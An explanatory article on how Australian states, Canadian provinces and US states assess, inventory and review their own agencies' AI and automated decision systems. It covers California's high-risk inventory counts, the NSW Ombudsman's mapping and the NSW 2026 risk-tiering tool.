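# How states and provinces check their own use of AI: assessments, review boards and results

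## What state and provincial AI assurance is

AI assurance means the checks a government uses to satisfy itself that an AI system is lawful, safe and fit for its purpose. Australian states and territories, Canadian provinces and US states each run their own version for their own agencies, such as police forces, health departments and licensing offices. The checks cover software that an agency builds, buys or switches on inside a product it already has. New South Wales (NSW) launched Australia's first compulsory scheme in 2022, according to iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*. Most of the other schemes began between 2023 and 2025.

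### Why the states and provinces

In a federation, the national government handles defence, immigration and most taxes. States and provinces run police forces, schools, many public hospitals and the offices that license drivers, builders and nurses. Canadian provinces and US states also decide many claims for welfare and health benefits. A state's AI system therefore often affects a particular person, who cannot switch to another provider.

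States and provinces already use AI in quite varied ways. The minister for digital government listed train maintenance and the protection of hospital patients from sepsis in the foreword to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022). Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* describes a project that matches faces to speed up the checks people must pass before they work with children. Ontario plans to make residents prove their identity by facial recognition before they use certain government services online, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). If a face match fails, someone may have to wait to start a job or get a service.

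A government's AI rules do not always cover every public service it runs. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) binds Western Australia's police force and state-owned trading enterprises but only encourages universities and local councils to comply. In NSW, a government circular makes the state's AI rules compulsory for every agency, including NSW Health. The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* applies to ministries and provincial agencies but not to hospitals. A separate statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, could cover hospitals and universities, but only once the government makes regulations under it. Scassa, a Canadian law professor, has written that this delay leaves a governance gap, and Global News reported that the province's privacy commissioner pressed the same point.

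### Governing one's own use, and regulating companies

State and provincial AI assurance falls under laws that set requirements for a government's own agencies before and while they use AI. People often confuse these laws with ones that regulate private companies. California's SB 53, for example, puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, whoever their customers are.

The difference matters mostly because a state is separate from the companies it regulates and can take them to court, but it is checking itself when it governs its own use of AI. A central agency writes rules for the other departments, and the ministers in charge of both may sit in the same cabinet. A department that ignores the rules is unlikely to face a fine, and its budget comes from the same treasury as the central agency's.

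These rules affect suppliers indirectly. NSW issued an AI Operational Policy in August 2026 that is not mandatory for third-party suppliers, universities or local government, according to Gliddon's *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (2026). Québec goes further by requiring each public body to make sure that its suppliers also respect the principles in the digital ministry's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025). The duty still rests on the public body, and suppliers follow the principles as a condition of doing business with it.

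### The basic terms, with a chatbot as the example

Suppose an agency wants to put a chatbot on its website to help people apply for a public service. The NSW Government uses almost the same example in *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, which announced a redesigned assessment in early 2026.

Officials first have to decide whether the chatbot is an **automated decision system**, meaning software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. A chatbot that only explains the form is a borderline case, but one that tells an applicant she does not qualify, or passes a score to the official handling her claim, clearly meets the definition. In Ontario the distinction matters less than one might expect, because ministries must disclose AI use both when the public deals directly with a chatbot and when AI helps decide who is eligible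 for a benefit.

The agency that wants to use the system then completes its own risk assessment, called a **self-assessment**. Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the state's whole framework as a self-assessment. Under WA Government guidance, the project lead fills in an online form and a senior executive, the AI Accountable Officer, approves it. Starting with the project team makes sense because it knows the most about the chatbot, but an obvious weakness is that the team wants the chatbot to go ahead.

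**Inherent risk**, which Digital NSW calls intrinsic risk, is the risk of a use before counting any safeguards. The chatbot has inherent risk because it may collect sensitive personal information and may influence the advice that applicants receive. **Residual risk** is what the assessor judges to remain after safeguards such as a privacy review, security testing and a telephone line staffed by people. Inherent risk depends on fairly plain facts about the use, while residual risk depends on how well the safeguards will work, which before launch is partly a guess based on the team's confidence in its own plans. If a government sends only projects with high residual risk to outside reviewers, it can miss a dangerous system whose owner is too optimistic. If it goes by inherent risk, the reviewers will spend some of their time on systems that were already well controlled.

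A **risk tier** is the level, such as low, medium, high or critical, that decides which checks a system must pass. NSW now puts the application chatbot in its high tier. The *ACT AI Assurance Framework* (2025), from the Australian Capital Territory government, gives a public-facing chatbot as an example of mid-range risk, as NSW did in 2022. The difference may partly reflect what each chatbot does, since one that takes people through an application does more than one that gives opening hours. But each government also defines its own tiers, so the number of "high-risk" systems in one state is a poor guide to the number in another.

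If the chatbot is rated in a high tier, it will often go to a **review board**, a body outside the project team that examines a system and advises on it or approves it. In NSW this is the AI Review Committee, a group of independent experts and public servants led by Edward Santow, a former national Human Rights Commissioner. Its advice is not binding, and agencies keep full authority over the decision, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Under its AI policy (ACT Government, 2025), the Australian Capital Territory staffs its equivalent mainly with officials, so a review board can be outside the project team but still inside the government.

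### Robodebt, and why simple automation needs checking

The definition of an automated decision system includes software with no machine learning because very simple software can do great harm. The standard example is Robodebt, an Australian federal scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. To find welfare recipients who had been overpaid, it took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

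Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half. Averaging spreads her $26,000 in earnings across the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. This includes the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing and was entitled to the full payment, so she appears to owe the government money. The scheme sent people debt notices on this basis and left it to them to prove the figures wrong. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and unlawful.

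That calculation did not learn or predict anything, so it had no training data to test for bias. The useful questions were whether the law allowed averaging and whether an official looked at each case before the letter went out.

Governments differ on whether simple automation needs an assessment. Western Australia requires agencies to assess rules-based automation that does not learn or adapt, a choice that iTnews linked to Robodebt, though its self-assessment form exempts online workflows and data entry tools (WA Government, 2025). The NSW policy of August 2026 excludes standard automation that follows predefined logic, and Gliddon gives deterministic rules-based processes as one example. A calculation like Robodebt's would need an assessment in Western Australia, but an agency in NSW could plausibly argue that it did not need one there. That argument might fail, because the exclusion covers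 only processes that make no predictions or recommendations used in decisions, and a debt notice looks much like the result of such a decision.

The NSW Audit Office, which examines the state's agencies on behalf of parliament, has taken a broader view. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* quotes it as writing that "the underlying principles apply to any program that affects people's rights". Applying them that widely is surely good administration, but it doesn't bring rules-based systems under the AI assessment if the policy excludes them.

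### The main regimes

Governments have used different legal routes to put these checks into force, and the route affects how easily a later government can drop them. A central department issues a circular or government-wide policy and can rewrite it. Ontario's directive has more authority because a cabinet committee issued it under a statute, and a ministry that wants an exemption has to make a business case to that committee.

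Québec governs its public bodies' use of AI through ministerial orders and binding written instructions. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique dates the first order on AI to 28 February 2024. In April 2025 the ministry told public bodies to stop acquiring, testing and deploying virtual assistants based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (*Foire aux questions*, 2025). In December 2025 it replaced that suspension with a list of required safeguards (*Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, 2025).

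US states have relied more on legislation. Vermont created a Division of Artificial Intelligence by statute in 2022 (Act 132), and Connecticut followed in 2023 with Public Act 23-16, which requires agencies to assess an AI system's impact before using it. In California, the governor signed an executive order on generative AI (N-12-23) in 2023, and the legislature passed an inventory law (AB 302) the same year. A new governor can revoke an executive order but needs the legislature to repeal a statute.

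| Government | Year begun | Legal form | Who assesses | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 2022 | Circular, then an operational policy (2026) | Agency | AI Review Committee, for high and critical risk; advice only |
| Western Australia | 2024 | Government-wide policy | Project lead, with approval by an accountable executive | AI Advisory Board, above set thresholds; advice only |
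| Queensland | 2026 (current policy) | Government-wide policy | Agency | No central board named in the policy |
| Australian Capital Territory | 2025 | Government-wide policy | Project team and responsible officers | AI Advisory Group, for every project in scope |
| Ontario | 2024 | Cabinet directive | Ministry | AI Executive Steering Committee endorses; a council of IT executives approves |
| Québec | 2024 | Ministerial orders and binding instructions | Each public body | The body's own designated authority |
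| California | 2023 | Executive order and statute | Agency | Department of Technology |
| Connecticut | 2023 | Statute | Agency, before use | Department of Administrative Services, during use |
| Vermont | 2022 | Statute | Division of Artificial Intelligence | Advisory council, which advises the division |

The Queensland Government's earlier *Artificial intelligence governance policy* mentioned the government's standard risk assessment only under the heading of advice. The 2026 version makes that assessment, or an agreed equivalent, compulsory.

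Except in Vermont, the agency that wants the system assesses it. The jurisdictions differ mainly in who makes the decision, shown in the last column. Ontario gives a central body the power to approve, NSW and Western Australia have boards that can only advise, and Québec leaves the decision, including whether to accept any residual privacy risk, to the public body. Québec kept one outside check in a June 2024 order, which says that public bodies' compliance with its principles may be verified under the province's law on government information technology (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024).

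### The usual sequence of steps

No two governments follow quite the same procedure, but most of the pieces recur, and for the application chatbot they would run roughly like this:

1. The agency enters the chatbot in an inventory, a list of the AI or automated decision systems that the government uses. In NSW registration now comes first and determines whether the chatbot needs an assessment at all.
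2. The project team completes the self-assessment and arrives at a risk tier. For a high-risk chatbot in NSW, that brings in a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements.
3. If the tier or another trigger calls for it, the agency refers the chatbot to a review board. Money can be a trigger as well as risk: Western Australia refers any AI project that costs more than $5 million.
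4. Where a company supplies the chatbot, the agency tests the product, or asks for evidence of someone else's tests, before it signs the contract.
5. After launch, staff watch how the chatbot behaves and repeat the assessment when something important changes.
6. The central agency, an auditor or an ombudsman checks whether the agency did what the rules required.

In practice, the steps repeat and overlap. Western Australia asks for a new assessment during design, after a pilot, before launch, once the system is running, and before any major change. It also lets a project continue while the board is considering it. The Australian Capital Territory has a stricter order. The official with authority over the project cannot approve continuing it until the team has submitted the assessment to the advisory group.

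## Finding out which AI systems a government uses

A government's inventory usually begins as a survey. Officials in a central agency write a definition of what they are looking for, email it to the other agencies and add up the answers. Each agency has to find out which systems its staff use and then decide which ones fit the definition. A mistake at either step can leave a system off the list, and it may then never reach an assessment or a review board. California and New South Wales have both published their counts, along with enough about their methods to explain the numbers.

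### What California told its agencies to report

AB 302, which the California Legislature passed as *Department of Technology* (2023), requires the state's technology department to make an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems and to report on it to two legislative committees every year until 2029. It covers systems that agencies have only proposed as well as those they already use. To count as an automated decision system at all, software has to meet four conditions:

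- It derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.
- It issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- The output assists or replaces a decision in which an official has discretion.
- It materially affects people.

The system is high-risk if the decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The statute gives access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. It introduces them with "including", so other serious decisions can count too, but an official reading quickly could easily take these six areas, which don't cover unemployment benefits, as the whole test.

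AB 302 excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases. It also excludes the courts, the legislature and the University of California, but covers the separate California State University.

The inventory must describe the decisions each system supports, the alternatives to it, any research on how well it works, the personal data it uses and the safeguards in place. A legislator should learn quite a lot from a full entry, but getting agencies to make the entries has been difficult.

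### The first count was zero

California's technology department contacted 204 state bodies in 2024 and sent them weekly reminders. It told the legislature that 198 replied and none reported a high-risk system (California Department of Technology, 2025). Since 97% replied, missing replies can't explain much of the result. The prisons department and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, both replied.

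Reporters at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, found this hard to believe. The prisons department was giving most inmates scores that predict reoffending, and one of its tools was COMPAS, a commercial product that critics have accused of racial bias. The employment department had stopped payments on 1.1 million unemployment claims over Christmas and New Year in 2020, after software from Thomson Reuters scored claimants for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. In 2025 the department refused to say whether it still used the software, arguing that the information could help criminals.

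Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department knew only what agencies reported. Even when an agency had a contract for a product, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it". When the reporters asked whether the prison and unemployment systems met the definition, he said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law.

Meanwhile, legislative staff had estimated in three analyses that a bill to make agencies assess the algorithms they use in consequential decisions about people would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If agencies had no such systems, it is hard to see why the assessments would cost that much. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. That is possible, but AB 302 also covers proposed systems.

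### The second count, and why it was higher

For 2025 the department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before, partly because the state university now answered once for all its campuses. It received 175 responses and excused the other seven agencies, most because another agency's response covered them. Four agencies reported a total of eight systems, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*.

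| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores a person's needs and steers them to treatment or training | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release to parole | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends how to respond to a parole violation and whether to end someone's parole | In use |
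| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates whether a student's work came from AI | In use |
| Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Department of Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
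| Customised GPT for job applications | California State University | Picks out applicants who meet the minimum qualifications | Trial, discontinued |

At least one of these systems was clearly in use when the agencies reported none. The prisons department had used COMPAS for a decade or more, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The Thomson Reuters software was probably in use too, given what happened in 2020, but the employment department refused to discuss it. The inventory doesn't give start dates for the systems in use, so it is harder to be sure about the others. The hiring trial, however, began at one university campus in spring 2025, after the first survey had closed, and stopped in October.

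The Static Risk Assessment scores each person from 1 to 5. People who score 5 cannot join the prisons department's community reentry programmes and face the strictest category of parole supervision. The department cannot change a computer-generated score, so the person has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

KPBS attributes the higher count to more thorough checking by the technology department, which met agencies and questioned them about their systems. There were four questions:

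1. Are the automated decision features switched on?
2. Does the system affect actual people in a legal or similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect?
4. Does it produce a simple output that staff act on at once, or a more complex one that feeds into a wider review?

These meetings can't really explain the increase, however, because the department held them only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Agencies put forward 15 systems, but after the follow-up six agencies withdrew seven of them, leaving eight. Another 165 agencies said they had nothing to report, and the department describes no interviews with them. They could file a late response if they noticed a mistake themselves.

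The count seems to have risen because the prisons department, the employment department and the university changed their answers. The technology department gives no reason for the change. CalMatters had named two of the three in its coverage of the first count, and embarrassment may have contributed more to the increase than the survey method did.

Most of the withdrawals look right. The state transport department had listed two tools for studying traffic, the stem cell agency had listed cybersecurity software, and the finance department had listed a tool for analysing bills in the legislature. None of these tools is used to make decisions about particular people. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling is harder to judge. The department said the system only compiled data, and the published explanation is a single short paragraph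 that largely repeats the statute's wording.

The fourth question is also rather loosely based on AB 302, which covers a score that merely assists a decision, whether or not the official looks at other evidence. An agency could read the question as allowing it to leave out any score that feeds into a wider review, which is how officials describe most scores. The California Department of Technology doesn't appear to have read it that way, since the unemployment fraud system stayed on the list even though the employment department called its output one of many factors. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals, but under what it calls a "federated governance model", each agency makes its own determination and the department can only offer guidance.

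Even with these weaknesses, the entries give legislators information that an empty list could not. The university recorded that outside studies had found false positives in AI writing detection, especially for non-native English speakers. The cannabis department admitted that it had done only market research on its image analyser, although it had tested the tool against its own inspectors on hundreds of images.

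### The NSW Ombudsman asks twice

The New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about state agencies and local councils, commissioned university researchers to make the state's first serious attempt at a list. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey they sent to 206 state departments and agencies and all 128 councils in 2023. Their definition was much wider than California's and covered any system that automated part of an administrative decision affecting people, with or without AI. It excluded clinical systems in hospitals and purely internal business processes.

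Participation was voluntary, and 112 of the 334 bodies, about a third, answered. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* reported that a quarter of 439 bodies responded, but that total appears to include agencies the researchers never surveyed. The state bodies reported 136 systems and the councils 77, for a total of 213.

The Ombudsman's staff then read the answers and noticed that several major departments had not replied at all. They wrote to every department, enclosed what its agencies had submitted, said that they intended to publish the list, and asked what was missing. This time every department responded. The final total was 275, made up of 198 state systems and 77 council ones, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). (iTnews also printed 257 in one place, probably by swapping two digits.)

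By sending a second letter, the Ombudsman raised the state government's count by nearly half without needing to use any legal powers. The main difference from California is that the Ombudsman also wrote to agencies that had reported nothing, while California questioned those that had reported something.

The Ombudsman's account of the exercise suggests why agencies leave systems out. Few departments had a unit that could see all their systems, so they had to ask around, and the officials they asked had other priorities. Some thought that publishing even a system's name would create a cyber security risk. Others said informally that colleagues might withhold details because they feared scrutiny or calls to switch the system off. Agencies also sometimes assumed that a system did not count if a person was involved at any point in the process, which would exclude nearly everything on California's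 list.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) lists systems as varied as software that recognises the calls of endangered frogs, cameras that look for rats on Lord Howe Island, and a partly automated decision tree that helps to classify prison inmates. The Ombudsman withheld the details of some systems at the agencies' request.

Adding up such entries isn't very informative, and Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting". At the registry of births, deaths and marriages, some staff thought the reportable system was the whole registry database, while others thought it was the online form for registering a birth, and either answer is reasonable. Large agencies with a lot of automation tended to report a few big systems, while small agencies tended to report many little systems, so an agency's total is a poor measure of how much it automates.

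### What public records add

Weatherall and colleagues also searched government websites, annual reports and tender records for words such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "automate". They found 977 possible uses of automated decision-making and judged 530 highly relevant. They could match only 12% to 18% of the systems in their survey to anything in the public records. iTnews reported 702 potential systems in addition to the survey's 275, a figure that seems to come from subtracting 275 from 977. That subtraction would make sense only if the search had found every system in the survey.

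This poor overlap is probably the most useful result of the exercise. Each method missed most of what the other found. If agencies had simply forgotten some systems, the search should have found the ones they reported plus some extras. Of nine systems that the education department reported, only one clearly matched a highly relevant public record. The researchers also found a 2017 tender for police-car equipment that reads number plates. No agency had mentioned this equipment in the survey, and the researchers could not tell whether the agency had forgotten to report it, had never bought it or had stopped using it years before.

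The 530 is therefore not a count of hidden systems, because web pages describe plans that nobody carried out and systems that no longer exist. A keyword search also misses software that an agency calls "online registration" and never describes as automated. Tender records yielded only 31 possible uses, ten of which seemed highly relevant.

The NSW Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would never produce a complete register. The NSW government later agreed to look for ways to improve visibility of high-risk systems, but did not agree to a public register of all automated decision systems, according to InnovationAus' *NSW Government to Explore Central AI Office* (2024). The government argued that such systems are widespread and have no agreed definition. Both points are true, but California's legislature dealt with the same problem by choosing a definition and limiting the list to high-risk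 uses.

### Auditors look at the registers

State auditors can examine an agency's records instead of relying on its answers to a survey. In 2025 the NSW Audit Office found 357 AI tools, some still pilots, at 21 of the 26 large agencies it reviewed, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. This total isn't comparable with the Ombudsman's count of 198 state systems roughly a year earlier, because the auditors counted AI tools of any kind, including ones for cyber security and office work, at a small group of agencies, while the Ombudsman counted systems that affect decisions about people. Many of the Ombudsman's systems have no AI in them.

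The Audit Office of NSW recommended in 2025 that agencies set up a central inventory of their AI. When it returned the next year to ten agencies with heavy or promising uses of AI, all ten had a register. Only six registers covered all the AI that the agency used, while the other four listed only systems that had already gone through the state's AI assessment (*Internal controls and governance 2026*, 2026).

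A register of the second kind lists only systems that have been assessed, so it cannot do a register's main job of showing officials which systems have not been assessed. The same audit found projects that had gone without an assessment, so this was a real gap. NSW's newer rules put registration before assessment, which should help if agencies follow that order.

### Definitions, ready-made products and added features

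All these totals depend on what officials decided to leave out. The most common choice is to list only AI, but such an inventory would have missed one of the worst failures in New South Wales, which involved no AI. Revenue NSW collects fines and debts for the state, and it automated its garnishee orders, which take money directly from a person's bank account. It issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The Ombudsman obtained legal advice that the system had operated unlawfully for about three years because no authorised person had considered whether to make each order.

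California's definition has a similar gap. The state's health care access department withdrew its funding portal from the 2025 list partly because the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. On that reasoning, software that determines who qualifies for public money can be left off the list if it only applies fixed rules. Robodebt's averaging would probably have been left off too, unless someone had successfully argued that it was data analytics.

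Exemptions for ready-made products can remove even more. Weatherall and colleagues noted in 2024 that the NSW framework of 2022 did not apply to off-the-shelf software, which agencies often bought, according to the survey answers. A similar exemption could hide much of California's inventory. Of its six systems in use, COMPAS, Proctorio, Turnitin and the Thomson Reuters software are commercial products. The argument for the exemption is that no agency can assess every spreadsheet and email program it buys, but exam-monitoring software that accuses a student of cheating affects the student in the same way whether the university wrote it or bought it.

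Suppliers can also add AI to platforms and cloud services that agencies already use. The Audit Office of NSW found that this accounted for part of the growth in agencies' use of AI. Nobody starts a project or signs a new contract when this happens, so nothing prompts an official to fill in the form. The auditors also found that most of the ten agencies did not track their AI costs centrally, which removes another way to notice the added AI.

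The California Science Center, a state museum, first reported a camera system as high-risk, then withdrew the report, partly because the system's automated features were switched off and managers had no plans to use them. That is a sensible answer under AB 302, but it would no longer be correct if someone changed a setting to turn those features on.

General-purpose assistants are even harder to track. KPBS pointed out that California's inventory leaves out Poppy, an assistant for state employees that runs on models such as Anthropic's Claude, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. The inventory's definition excludes these tools if staff use them to draft documents, since a draft letter is not a score or a recommendation about a person. But the university did list the customised GPT used in the discontinued hiring trial, because of what it did with job applications. California has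 a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which the governor ordered in 2023. CalMatters asked for a copy, but the state's chief information security officer refused, calling disclosure an unnecessary security risk.

Governments can get round the problem by listing uses instead of products, as Ontario does in its published list of AI use cases. Use-case lists suit assistants better. If a ministry used one assistant both to summarise letters and to sort benefit claims, a list of products would have a single harmless-looking entry, while a list of use cases would have a separate entry for sorting claims, which would plainly need attention. But the ministry has to know how its staff use the assistant. The NSW auditors listed unapproved AI among the risks that agencies' registers may miss, and employees who use a tool without permission are unlikely to report it.

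## Setting the risk tier in New South Wales and Western Australia

Once a system is on an inventory, officials assign it a risk tier, which largely determines whether anyone outside the agency will examine it. New South Wales has used three methods for setting the tier since 2022. In the first two, agencies judged how much risk would remain after their own safeguards, though the 2024 version set a higher threshold for outside review. Since January 2026, a tool has calculated the tier from an official's answers to 16 questions. Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory took much of their wording from the first NSW version. Both still rate the risk that remains after safeguards, but have made that rating less decisive.

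### New South Wales in 2022: agencies rate themselves

The NSW Government's first framework had five risk levels, from very low to very high, with examples of each. The main factor was whether a system was "operational", meaning that it worked on live data and led to some action. Software that reported on old, non-sensitive data was very low risk. Public-facing chatbots and red light cameras were midrange, and loan application systems and anti-lock brakes were high. The very high level was for systems that could harm people's wellbeing with no human involved, such as automatic reviews of who is eligible for benefits.

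To rate a system, officials answered 25 questions on matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Some answers were meant to stop a project, such as an admission that the team had not considered any alternative to AI. Officials also filled in tables of possible harms, including misapplied fines and incorrect advice, and rated each one from negligible to irreversible. According to a note under the tables, they were to rate the risk that remained after safeguards. They had few objective measures. One exception was sensitive data, where a group of more than 50 identifiable people counted as very low risk and a group of fewer than five as very high.

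The agency had to split responsibility for the assessment among officials, so that the person in charge of the project's outcomes was not also vouching for its technical performance. If the officials could not answer a question, they had to treat it as a midrange risk and start with a pilot.

A review body had to examine the assessment if any residual risk was midrange or higher, if the project cost more than $5 million, or if it drew on the Digital Restart Fund, which pays for state technology projects. The document described the review body as "still a work in progress", although the minister praised an existing AI Review Committee in the foreword. A later page recommended, but did not require, an outside committee for systems with high or very high risks, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory review from midrange upwards.

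The application chatbot would have started at midrange risk under these rules. But if officials decided that a privacy review, security testing and a telephone line reduced every risk to low, a cheap chatbot could launch without outside review.

Digital NSW presents EduChat, a chatbot the state built for schools, as a model case of this process. The team used the 2022 framework to identify high risks, and central officials advised the team on what to consider before launch. One concern was conversations about mental health. The account gives no risk ratings from before and after the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much difference they made.

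### The higher threshold of 2024

The arrival of ChatGPT and similar tools prompted a revision. The NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) added seven screening questions before the self-assessment. Officials had to say whether the system:

- influences government decisions with legal or similar effects
- triggers a real-world action
- operates autonomously
- automates a critical step in a decision
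- uses or produces sensitive information
- could harm someone if it failed or if people misused it
- produces results that nobody can explain

A single yes marked the use as potentially "elevated risk", and officials who were unsure had to assume that it was. Almost any useful public service system could presumably harm someone if it failed, so few systems probably avoided this label.

The more important change was to what happened after the self-assessment. An agency now had to go to the AI Review Committee only if a high or very high risk remained, according to *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025). If the remaining risk was midrange, the agency had to run a pilot and get an independent risk audit, but it only had to consider going to the committee. InnovationAus reported that the new rules would take effect in October 2024.

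The change made it easier for agencies to avoid the committee. In 2022 an agency had to judge every remaining risk to be low, whereas from 2024 midrange was enough. The change did not simply remove scrutiny, though, because an independent audit can be at least as thorough as a committee meeting.

Project cost also no longer seems to be a trigger in its own right. *NSW Digital Journey*, a set of slides by Digital NSW official Bateman (2025), shows cost affecting only how a high-risk project reaches the committee. High-risk projects over $5 million go through the state's general assurance process for technology, while teams with cheaper ones email the committee's secretariat. The NSW Government's launch statement, *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, mentioned only projects that were both high-risk and over $5 million, so readers could have concluded that cheaper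 projects were exempt.

Digital NSW, however, said that the state now designated solutions using generative AI as higher risk. It is unclear whether an agency had to refer a chatbot that it thought had good safeguards, because the designation was based on the technology, while referral depended on how much risk the agency thought remained after safeguards.

An agency could also avoid the framework by deciding that its system was not AI. NSW defined AI loosely, as a computer's ability to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, and told officials to use the framework if in doubt. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that officials have reasons not to, since the AI label brings extra work and possibly outside scrutiny. They examined 163 automated systems in NSW agencies and found that three-fifths of those they judged high-risk under the NSW framework did not meet the European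 Union's definition of AI. This suggests that the definition may matter more than any risk threshold. It does not show how many systems NSW agencies left out, because the researchers could not apply the NSW definition from outside government and used the European one instead.

### How the 2026 tool sets the tier

Pollock (2026), in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, reported the launch of the framework's third version on 27 January 2026. The state's Office for AI designed it, and Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, refined and tested the scoring. Officials answer 16 questions, including how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and what decisions it affects. A spreadsheet then gives them a risk tier and a list of compulsory steps. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, an agency cannot answer the questions and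 then decide for itself that it has nothing more to do.

CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* describes ten dimensions used in the scoring. Three are intrinsic risks, which CSIRO defines as those that exist whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. The other seven depend on how the system is designed. The right-hand column below applies each dimension to the application chatbot as an illustration.

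| Dimension | Type | What it might mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and domain | Intrinsic | Is it for a fishing licence or a disability payment? |
| Irreversibility of harm | Intrinsic | Can a person who got bad advice still apply later? |
| Affected population and vulnerability | Intrinsic | Are many applicants ill, poor or new to English? |
| Autonomy and human override | Design | Can staff step into a conversation? |
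| Data sensitivity and processing | Design | Does it collect health or income details? |
| Redress and correction | Design | Can applicants get a mistake put right? |
| Lifecycle maturity | Design | Is it an early trial or an established service? |
| Control and transparency | Design | Can the agency see how it produces its answers? |
| Security and operational context | Design | Does an outside company host it? |
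| Decision directness | Design | Does it explain the form, or say who qualifies? |

Digital NSW and CSIRO use the word "intrinsic" differently. Digital NSW says its tool measures intrinsic risk because the tool assesses the system before counting any mitigations. That assessment includes autonomy and data, which CSIRO puts under design. The tier is best understood as the inherent risk of the system as designed.

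The logic that turns answers into a tier has four layers:

1. The intrinsic-risk layer treats some uses as high-risk by default, namely those that involve health, safety or fundamental rights, or that could do irreversible harm.
2. The pattern-matching layer looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that offers no redress.
3. The safety-net layer looks for high risks that the first two layers may have missed, and for new patterns of design risk.
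4. The score-based layer adds up the answers, classifies the total and compares the result with the earlier layers. A mismatch suggests an unusual case.

CSIRO combines rules and scores because each has a weakness. A fixed rule gives the same result every time but can miss the context. In a simple total, many harmless answers can hide one very serious feature, and the result depends on where the designers put the cut-offs. Some risks also make each other worse. CSIRO's example is high autonomy, outside hosting and a lack of human oversight, which might each be tolerable alone but may raise the overall risk when combined. Its article doesn't give the weights or cut-offs, or explain which result applies when the layers give different ones.

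The tool also lists 32 critical uses that its designers defined in advance. CSIRO names only one of them, health diagnosis. Presumably a match puts the system in a top tier whatever its score, so the list is difficult to get round except by describing the use as something else.

After the first 16 questions, officials do a "deep dive", answering follow-up questions chosen according to their earlier answers. A diagram in CSIRO's article appears to show a bank of 349 follow-up questions, and CSIRO links each to particular risks, suggested treatments and legal requirements. Digital NSW's Daniel Ward said that the deep dive is only for higher-risk uses. But Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a web page that the agency has since updated for the new tool, calls it optional but recommended. Under that wording, a team could send a critical system to the committee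 without doing the deep dive.

The designers left out questions of the form "have you used this safeguard?" so that a team cannot lower its tier by ticking boxes for training and audits. But the seven design dimensions include human override and a way to correct mistakes, which are both safeguards in the ordinary sense. A team can therefore still lower its tier with some safeguards, mostly ones it has to build into the service.

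### CSIRO's tests

CSIRO ran the tool's logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. These included 20 reference cases for which the testers already had an expected tier. The reference cases came from real NSW projects, examples in the European Union's AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO reports that the tool consistently identified the high-risk cases and gave the expected results.

Its article gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many systems the tool rated too low or too high. It also doesn't explain how the testers judged the other cases, or how many landed in each tier. Twenty reference cases are weak evidence of accuracy by themselves. A tool that was wrong 14% of the time would still get 20 random cases right about once in every 20 attempts. If only seven of the 20 were high-risk, a tool that missed 35% of high-risk systems would catch all seven just as often. The cases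 were not random either, since the testers seem to have picked ones whose tier was already clear, and those are probably easier than most.

CSIRO also helped to calibrate the scoring that it tested, and it doesn't say whether it set some cases aside for the final test. If it tuned the cut-offs on the cases it used in that test, good results would be unsurprising.

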